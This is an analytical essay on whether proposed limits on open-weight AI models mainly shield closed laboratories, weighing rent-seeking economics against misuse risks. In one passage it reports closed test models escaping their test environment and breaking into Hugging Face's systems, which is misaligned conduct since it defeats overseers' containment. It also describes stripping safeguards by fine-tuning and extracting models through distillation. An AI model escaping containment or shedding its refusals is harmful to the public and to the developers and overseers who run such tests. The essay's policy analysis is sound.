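# Do Limits on Open-Weight AI Models Protect Incumbents? The Rent-Seeking Argument and the Safety Reply

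## Open weights, the limits proposed on them, and the theory of rent-seeking

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or "weights", that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access. Since 2023 US politicians and researchers have proposed limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models, mostly arguing that criminals or hostile states could misuse them. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and many open-source developers object that such limits would mainly shield the closed laboratories, the incumbents in this market, from cheap competition. This is an accusation of rent-seeking, the economic term for spending resources to win income through government action instead of by producing something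 of value. Safety advocates answer that a danger can justify a limit even if incumbents profit from it.

### What publication changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold nearly everything the model gained from it. Beam, which the US startup Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for any one query, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can run such a model without telling the developer.

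A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and users send it requests. The developer can therefore log or refuse a request, ban a customer, fix a fault overnight or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched off the copies that other people had downloaded.

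Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma write in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer enforce safeguards on the people who build on the model, patch the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses. Those people can also "fine-tune" the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can teach a model a medical specialty or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J. Meta's open Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models on difficult diagnostic cases from a Boston teaching hospital, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. A developer that regrets a release cannot recall the copies that others already hold.

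A rival can recover some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival sends the closed model a very large number of requests, saves the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. US officials accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models and then publishing the resulting models. Closed firms have some defences of their own. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, added a system to detect bulk extraction and cut the quotas of suspect accounts. Zhou reports that Anthropic estimated these measures reduced extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99 percent, and that it lost some revenue and spent engineering time on them.

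### The limits proposed in the United States

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2023 that developers of advanced general-purpose models be required to get a licence from a new oversight body. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm hired by the State Department to study AI risks, urged the government to consider outlawing publication of the weights of powerful models. Congress has enacted neither proposal. Nobel and colleagues point out that a law can also rule out open release without mentioning it, by requiring certifications that no open-weight developer could give. Their example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

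In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a formally voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

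Export controls have so far applied to closed models. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered two models that customers could use only through Anthropic's service, and both were available again on July 1.

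The newest proposals concern Chinese open-weight models, which drew more attention in Washington after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. By mid-October the government had put none of them on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. Zhou reports that two measures were still pending in Congress at that point. H.R. 10670 would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorization bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, including on models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones.

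In November, three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making US companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, and officials had taken no punitive action against a Chinese AI company. A private US firm with no government contracts could still download these models. Officials say they are worried about dependence on China and stolen intellectual property, so neither an argument about misuse by criminals nor a rebuttal of it necessarily applies to these measures.

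### Where the theory of rent-seeking comes from

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure the harm that monopolies do and found almost none. Two estimates for the United States were 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. The researchers counted only the purchases that customers gave up because of the higher price. They treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer, and so as no loss to society.

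Gordon Tullock replied in the 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* that firms use up real resources to obtain that transfer. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the example of a firm that spends $99 to force out its rivals and then earns a monopoly profit of $100. Properly accounted for, its profit is only $1, because the other $99 was used up in pursuing the privilege. Tullock was mainly interested in privileges that governments grant, and compared the pursuit of them with theft, in which both the thief and the prospective victim invest resources. Consumers who spend money to block a monopoly are like the prospective victim, and their spending also counts as part of the cost.

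Anne Krueger gave rent-seeking its name in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which looked at import licences. These are worth money because the holder can buy at the world price and sell at a higher domestic one. Where officials allotted licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could profit from enlarging a plant that already stood partly idle. Krueger estimated rents of all kinds at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. These are rough figures for the value of the rents, and Krueger did not measure how much people wasted in seeking them. Krueger also remarked that most people who seek rents do not think of themselves as doing so, which means that someone can be accused of rent-seeking without being accused of bad faith.

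Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry usually prefers a barrier to entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. It also wants the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers wanted margarine suppressed. Stigler's strongest example is the railways' campaign against trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, because those competed with the trains.

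Open-weight models are substitutes of this kind. The Jerusalem Post reports that US companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and perform well enough. Under Stigler's theory, a closed laboratory would gain from a limit on open-weight models, but the theory cannot establish whether any laboratory has sought one. Stigler also acknowledged that some substitutes cannot be controlled. A bus company, for example, can do little about people who share cars. Weights that thousands of people have already copied may well be beyond control too.

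Commentators now call Stigler's argument "regulatory capture", often loosely. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term only when industry influence produces an outcome against the public interest, including through lobbying that weakens rules. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed feared that capture would leave regulation too weak or prevent it entirely. By this definition, a critic who alleges capture has to show that the public loses, not just that a firm gains.

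A rule can help a firm even when the firm has to obey it. Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that the firm gains if, at its current output, the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. If a rule adds $1 to the cost of each extra unit that rivals produce and 10 cents to a large firm's average cost, and the price then rises by 40 cents, the large firm gains 30 cents a unit. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that benefits. A duty to monitor users would come close to this extreme, since a closed laboratory can already monitor its own servers, while an open-weight developer cannot comply however much it spends. The gain depends, however, on customers lacking alternatives. If they can download a foreign model that the rule does not cover, the price hardly rises.

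Firms that want such a rule rarely have to argue for it alone. As an official reviewing federal regulations in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared that costly rules would be repealed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors are shut that day. Critics who apply the theory to AI cast safety advocates as the Baptists and laboratories that keep their model weights closed as the bootleggers. The theory explains why the coalition is strong, but it does not establish whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

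Mancur Olson's work explains why the losers from rent-seeking often fail to stop it. Imagine a rule that costs 100 million people $10 each and brings five firms $200 million each. No consumer will spend a week fighting over $10, especially when someone else's effort would protect them just as well, but each firm will pay for lobbyists. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. This applies only partly to open weights, because the students, small firms and hobbyists who download models are scattered but have allies with concentrated interests. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, has put about $800 million into Reflection AI and sells more chips when more people run their own models.

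### A contest with two organised sides

Tullock later devised a simple model for fights like this. The example here and its dollar figures are hypothetical. Closed firms value a limit on open weights at V1, and organised opponents value its defeat at V2. The two sides spend x1 and x2 on lobbying, and the limit passes with probability x1/(x1+x2), as in a lottery where every dollar buys one ticket.

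Each side spends until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. For the closed firms that means V1·x2/(x1+x2)² = 1, and for their opponents V2·x1/(x1+x2)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the sides spend in proportion to their stakes, and substituting back gives

- closed firms' spending: x1 = V1²V2/(V1+V2)²
- opponents' spending: x2 = V1V2²/(V1+V2)²
- probability that the limit passes: V1/(V1+V2)

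The two outlays add up to V1V2/(V1+V2), the total that Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, give for this lottery.

| Closed firms' stake (V1) | Opponents' stake (V2) | Closed firms spend | Opponents spend | Chance that the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4bn | $1bn | $0.64bn | $0.16bn | 80% |
| $4bn | $4bn | $1bn | $1bn | 50% |
| $8bn | $1bn | $0.79bn | $0.10bn | 89% |

When the opponents' stake rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, both sides spend more, and the total goes from $0.8 billion to $2 billion. When the closed firms' stake doubles instead, the opponents spend less. Nti proves both patterns for the general case in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*. The model assumes that a dollar buys the same influence on either side. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) surveys versions without that assumption, in which better access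 can make up for a smaller stake.

These formulas leave out the harm that the limit would prevent. With stakes of $4 billion and $1 billion, the limit passes four times in five whether open release of a model would cause $50 billion of expected damage or none. One could add safety advocates to the closed firms' side and count what they would pay to avert the damage, but V1 would then count a dollar of averted harm the same as a dollar of protected profit. The people who would be hurt and the users who would lose a free model count only so far as they organise. An economist can therefore use the contest to explain why a rule passed, but not to decide whether the rule is good.

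Regulation often benefits the public and favours big companies at the same time. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, accepts that some rules do this while improving health or safety on balance. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples. Large manufacturers bear the costs of drug approval more easily than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

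In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) also observed that a rule can raise both consumers' welfare and a producer group's rents. Under the test they offered, an analyst can discard the rent-seeking explanation if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring someone monopoly profits. If the rule could do both, the explanation remains possible, and the analyst still has to find out how much harm the rule prevents.

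## The case that limits would protect closed laboratories

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the accusation of rent-seeking in June 2023, three months before the two senators proposed licensing. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the law created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen adds that the bootleggers usually win, and that the Baptists serve as their cover even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformers wanted as a check on banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks grew much larger after the act, though that alone doesn't show that the law made them grow.

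Andreessen also grants that exposing people's motives does not answer their arguments, and that AI will make crime and terrorism easier. He proposes enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence, with no regulatory barriers to open source.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named the supposed bootleggers that October. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" aimed at regulatory capture. He told researchers who had warned of AI's dangers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were supplying these lobbyists with arguments. He expected that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies in China and on the US West Coast would control what everyone reads and sees.

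Altman told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things". But Fortune (2023) also quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who called open-sourcing very powerful AI a bad idea and then said that safety was not yet as salient a reason for secrecy as competition was. The remark explains why OpenAI kept its own work private, which any company may do. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted the law to stop others from publishing theirs.

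Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that several closed providers lobbied governments against open source partly to protect their revenue. Meta did not depend on selling access to models, he wrote, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's.

Some of these accusations came before the government had settled its policy on open models. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, told Axios (2024) that parts of President Biden's AI order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The order told the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study the risks and benefits of open models and recommend what to do. NTIA received 362 public comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model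 Weights RFC* summarizes Andreessen Horowitz's comment as urging NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition".

### How a limit would raise closed firms' income

The argument is that a limit that removed free open models would let closed laboratories charge more without improving anything. Meta (2024) told NTIA that open models set a "floor" for competition, so that no company can capture the basic technology and "extract undue rents". If a hospital can download a good enough model, a closed laboratory can charge the hospital only for what the closed model does better. Meta added that cheap access to models keeps a company that dominates them from dominating the products built on them.

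Even a limit that falls short of a ban can have this effect, because much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. Lawyers, auditors and test reports cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and half for a start-up that takes in $10 million. A laboratory that gives its weights away may have no sales to spread the cost over. This is the main point of what Andreessen Horowitz calls its "Little Tech" agenda, in which the firm asks for rules that let small companies compete with richer rivals.

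Legislators can weaken this objection by exempting small developers. The final version of California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, far more than most start-ups can afford. The open-weight developer that stood to be most affected was Meta, one of the richest companies in the world.

The harder problem for such developers is a duty to control what users do. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, an Andreessen Horowitz policy paper, write that SB 1047 threatened open-source developers because it required them to monitor and control downstream uses. This overstates the final text. After amendments, developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but they still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of a model did not enable catastrophic harm. An open-weight developer cannot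 supervise users after release, so it would have to judge in advance what anyone might do with the model. This is the strongest part of the case because it applies to rich and poor developers alike and does not depend on anyone's motives.

If a developer cannot control a dangerous model after release, a limit on open weights burdens that developer because of a real difference in risk. Critics of the limit still have to argue that the danger is small or that the limit would not reduce it.

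### The dispute of July 2026

This argument drew little attention for most of 2025 and early 2026, and the Trump administration had declared its support for open-weight models. Then on July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. *Kimi K3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that the lead of closed models over open ones, or of American models over Chinese ones, had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

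Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded in a widely read post that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Ball suggested that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. Ball also predicted that the administration might create diffuse "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. Officials can do this without banning anything, because a company's lawyers will advise against building a product on a model if they think a rule against it may be coming.

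Interconnects, which favours open models, agreed with Ball about the economics. Strong open models cut closed laboratories' profit margins, leaving them less to reinvest. Investors also value those laboratories lower and put in less money. The newsletter welcomed this because slower progress at the frontier would leave more time to solve safety problems, and cheaper models would spread AI to more businesses.

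The day after the announcement, David Sacks, an AI investor and White House adviser, warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement to Axios (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). He named no company, but five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block the release of frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue.

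On July 20 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American AI executives were warning about Chinese models, and the administration was reportedly considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, responded in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that such measures would force American start-ups to buy from a handful of closed services, at prices set by "the very incumbents advocating for restrictions". Two days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale.

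The fullest economic reply to Ball came on July 23 from Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that AI models are simply becoming a commodity. Linux is free and copied many functions of Windows, yet investment in computing continued. Profits moved to the phones, cloud services and applications built on Linux. A ban on open weights, Stout writes, would have "one clear beneficiary", a small group of US firms that the law would shield from competition.

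Stout also accuses Ball of a contradiction. In Stout's view, if the best models are far better than free ones, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch, the best models were not worth the premium. This is not quite a contradiction, though. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on a model worth $50 billion to its users, and a free near-copy appears four months later. The laboratory may collect only $6 billion, so it will not build the next model even though users would have gained from it. Governments grant patents to deal with this problem, but patents expire and their holders have to publish the invention. A limit on open weights would carry neither condition unless legislators wrote them in.

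Stout rejects the claim that China is dumping cheap models to ruin American firms, because a predator has to recover its losses later by raising prices, which is hard to do once people have the model file. Interconnects describes another route, in which Chinese policymakers want wide adoption first and expect profits later, as happened with cars and solar panels. Stout's most practical point is that a laboratory selling access can stop bulk copying through distillation more cheaply than a regulator can, because it sees the new accounts, payments and patterns of queries. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the government restricts open models instead of expecting closed laboratories to police their accounts, it shields those laboratories from the consequences of their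 own weak security.

On July 24 Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but urge the government to avoid "premature restrictions", treat distillation as a normal technique and pursue unlawful extraction through narrower legal means. OpenAI and Google signed later, and the expanded version of the letter lists more than 200 organisations. Anthropic was the only leading US laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, although Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open models.

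### What the firms did

If the charge is right, closed laboratories should back rules that burden their open-weight rivals more than themselves, and open-weight developers and their investors should oppose those rules. SB 1047 and the letter of July 2026 allow a rough check of this prediction.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | Open letter (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed later |
| Google | Opposed | Signed later |
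| Anthropic | Said the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs | Did not sign |
| Meta | Opposed | Signed at the start |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Signed at the start |

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz behaved as expected. Unexpectedly, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, also opposed the bill, even though open-source advocates considered it especially hard on open release. One explanation is that the bill would have exposed closed laboratories to new liability too, so by Salop and Scheffman's test they could reasonably expect to lose from it. The record on this bill fits poorly with LeCun's claim that three laboratories were lobbying together for regulatory capture.

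OpenAI's signature in 2026 on a letter against premature restrictions is weaker evidence, because signing required little of the company and ruled out few policies. In the same month, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI said it supported open source within a "national framework", but did not explain how the framework would work. It also campaigned against distillation, and advocates of open models fear that a broad rule on distillation would also restrict independently trained models. A closed laboratory could therefore publicly oppose a ban and still gain from another rule that restricts open models.

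Anthropic comes closest to what the rent-seeking argument predicts. It wants the government to be able to stop releases, and developers of open-weight models would find it harder to satisfy a safety tester because they cannot withdraw a model once it is released. Anthropic also has a lot to protect, since it was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. But the rules it supports would bind Anthropic as well. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the results, and would let the state attorney general seek civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

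Anthropic's proposals would also be a poor way to keep prices up. US regulators cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing, so if they limited American releases, customers could still use Chinese models unless the government barred those too. According to Axios, Amodei argued that barring US companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. A firm that only wanted to remove cheap competition would have argued the opposite. This doesn't prove that Anthropic is free of self-interest, but it makes it less likely that rent-seeking alone explains its position.

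Election money divides the industry along yet another line. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the leading investor in open-source AI, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These are early sums, and both groups campaign on AI regulation in general, so nobody can say how much of the money concerns open weights. Still, an investor in open models and an executive of a closed laboratory are funding the same campaign against strict regulation, which started with commitments of more than five times what Anthropic gave.

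### Who gains if the limits fail

Opponents of limits also have commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) discloses that the firm is a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Andreessen's 2023 essay counts safety researchers as bootleggers if they are paid to raise the alarm, and an investor who profits when regulation fails is also a bootlegger by that test.

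Many of the companies that signed the July letter sell products that customers use together with a model. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, CoreWeave and Lambda sell computing capacity, and Perplexity and Replit sell applications. When models become cheaper, people use more of them and buy more of these other products. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* describes how the cost of models affects the start-ups in which this venture firm invests. Payments for models are part of a start-up's cost of production, so they reduce its gross margin. A start-up with a gross margin of 80 percent has 80 cents of each dollar of revenue left for engineering and sales, but the cost of running models has reduced that to 45 cents at many AI start-ups.

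*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) finds self-interest on every side. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, discloses that job and a dependence on open models for academic research. In Artzi's account, Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, while Hugging Face needs models to host. Artzi also asks who will pay for open models in the long run. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and electricity. If the distillation claims are true, open-weight developers are partly relying on research that closed laboratories paid for.

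These interests differ from the one that critics attribute to closed laboratories. Nvidia's extra sales would not be rents in the economist's sense, because they would come from customers who freely chose to buy more chips, not from a rule that kept a rival out. Tullock would still count the money spent on the campaign as a cost of the fight. If open release harms third parties, defeating a limit lets the sellers keep their profits while others bear the damage, as when a factory defeats a limit on pollution.

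Some advocates of open models want government support as well as freedom from limits. The letter's signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared training data. Ramaswamy and Perault propose public funding for open-source AI and want agencies to consider open-source tools when they buy software. Andreessen's 2023 essay, by contrast, said start-ups should receive no government assistance. Public money for open models may be a sound investment, but companies that lobby for it are also seeking income through government.

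Meta shows how quickly a company's interest can change. In its 2024 comment to NTIA, Meta already warned that, given training costs, publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all". In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. When Interconnects listed the leading models a year later, it marked Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as open-weight, but not Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell access to them. If Meta starts to rely on selling access, the same reasoning implies that it would benefit from limits on other developers' open weights.

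## The case that the risks justify limits whoever gains

Even if Anthropic wanted limits on open-weight models purely to protect its profits, the limits could still be good policy, because a supporter's motives do not change how many attacks a rule prevents. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, compares AI rules with food-safety rules. Restaurant chains probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but the public is still better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison makes AI regulation look somewhat better than it is, because far fewer companies can afford to train a leading model than to open a restaurant. A rule that drove out two or three AI developers could leave customers with little choice.

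A commercial motive is still a good reason to read a rule closely. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) notes that bootleggers usually care about a rule's details, while the Baptists may care more about the principle. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required costly scrubbers, which clean the smoke, at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Groups tied to high-sulphur coal celebrated, and so did most environmentalists. The coal producers' support did not show that cutting pollution was a mistake, but it did explain why the act required scrubbers even where cleaner coal would have been enough. Each requirement in a limit on open weights deserves the same check.

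### Why published weights are harder to make safe

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. As The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains, this training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and use it. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since its release.

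Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy (2026) recounts this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* but does not say whether the instructions would have worked. The episode is good evidence that the model's refusals were gone, but it does little to show that an amateur could make the virus.

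The harm also depends on how well defenders keep up. In computer security they have a chance, because a model that finds a flaw can also help to fix it. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) accepts that attackers have an advantage, since they need only one weakness and can reuse it. But it also describes a break-in in July 2026 that keeping model weights secret did not prevent. OpenAI was testing closed models with some of their refusals turned down when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The defenders were hampered because they had to work with commercial models that restricted the security tasks they needed.

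Defenders have fewer advantages in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable enough model could help people quickly make pandemic viruses from widely available materials. Building a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme against Covid-19. If that is right, giving everyone the same model would not let defenders keep up with attackers, and the case for limits is strongest here.

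### Advocates who do not sell AI

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, suggested that large technology companies were promoting fears of human extinction for their own ends. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Business Insider also quoted LeCun's response that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models. By saying "inadvertently," LeCun avoided accusing the two scientists of bad faith. Hinton could accept LeCun's prediction about who would benefit and still think the danger justified a ban.

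Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit research organisation LawZero, has hardly acted as an ally of the closed laboratories. In October 2026 he published an open appeal urging researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. The same month he, Hinton and 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The demand for disclosure would embarrass the supposed bootleggers, because several of the year's best-known breaches involved closed models.

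Bengio's position on open weights is less absolute than LeCun's criticism implies. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that openness is a matter of degree, because a developer can choose among many levels of access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, sets out 16 unsolved problems. It warns that people can modify open weights arbitrarily and use them without oversight, but credits open models with allowing more open research and testing.

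Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Their listed affiliations included universities, think tanks and a consultancy's research institute, but no AI laboratory. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the non-profit Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that developers can show to be safer.

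Critics such as Andreessen look for financial interests behind such work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Seger worked, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the AI laboratory Anthropic. This connection is a reason to check the centre's judgements about which risks matter, but it has little bearing on whether safeguards can be removed from a published model, which anyone can test by downloading one.

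Few of these advocates are campaigning for a ban. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about superintelligent AI, finds in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral. A few propose policies that would rule out open weights, which they describe as collateral damage. Yandle's theory needs Baptists who vocally support the rule the bootleggers want, and there seem to be few of them on open weights.

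Alexander would not seek a ban now either. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives society some warning. Alexander also expects AI to make a bioterrorist attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and thinks governments would act after the first small disaster. Advocates who pushed for an early ban would have used up their political influence and probably lost anyway.

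The weakness in this plan is that weights cannot be recalled. A ban passed after the first attack would stop the next release, but the model the attackers used would still be on thousands of computers. Another problem, which Alexander concedes, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while it could still serve as a warning.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

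On July 27, 2026, three days after the open letter on open weights appeared, Amodei answered the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This fear doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse powerful models, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect. But he rejected a ban on their use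 by US businesses, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He added that such a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

Critics and safety advocates can agree that a rule with this design would enrich incumbents and leave the danger where it was.

Amodei asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling
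- action against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

The first two would also slow down some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so a bootlegger could support them too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya is sceptical of how Amodei justifies them. AI companies have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books, which makes it awkward for them to complain about others copying model outputs. Anthropic also sells models to the US government, so its objection is to powerful AI in the hands of the wrong state. Mishcon thinks this objection may well be correct as US policy but does not count it as a safety argument.

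The testing proposal addresses misuse most directly. Amodei wrote that tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. Testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest.

### Whether an equal test is neutral

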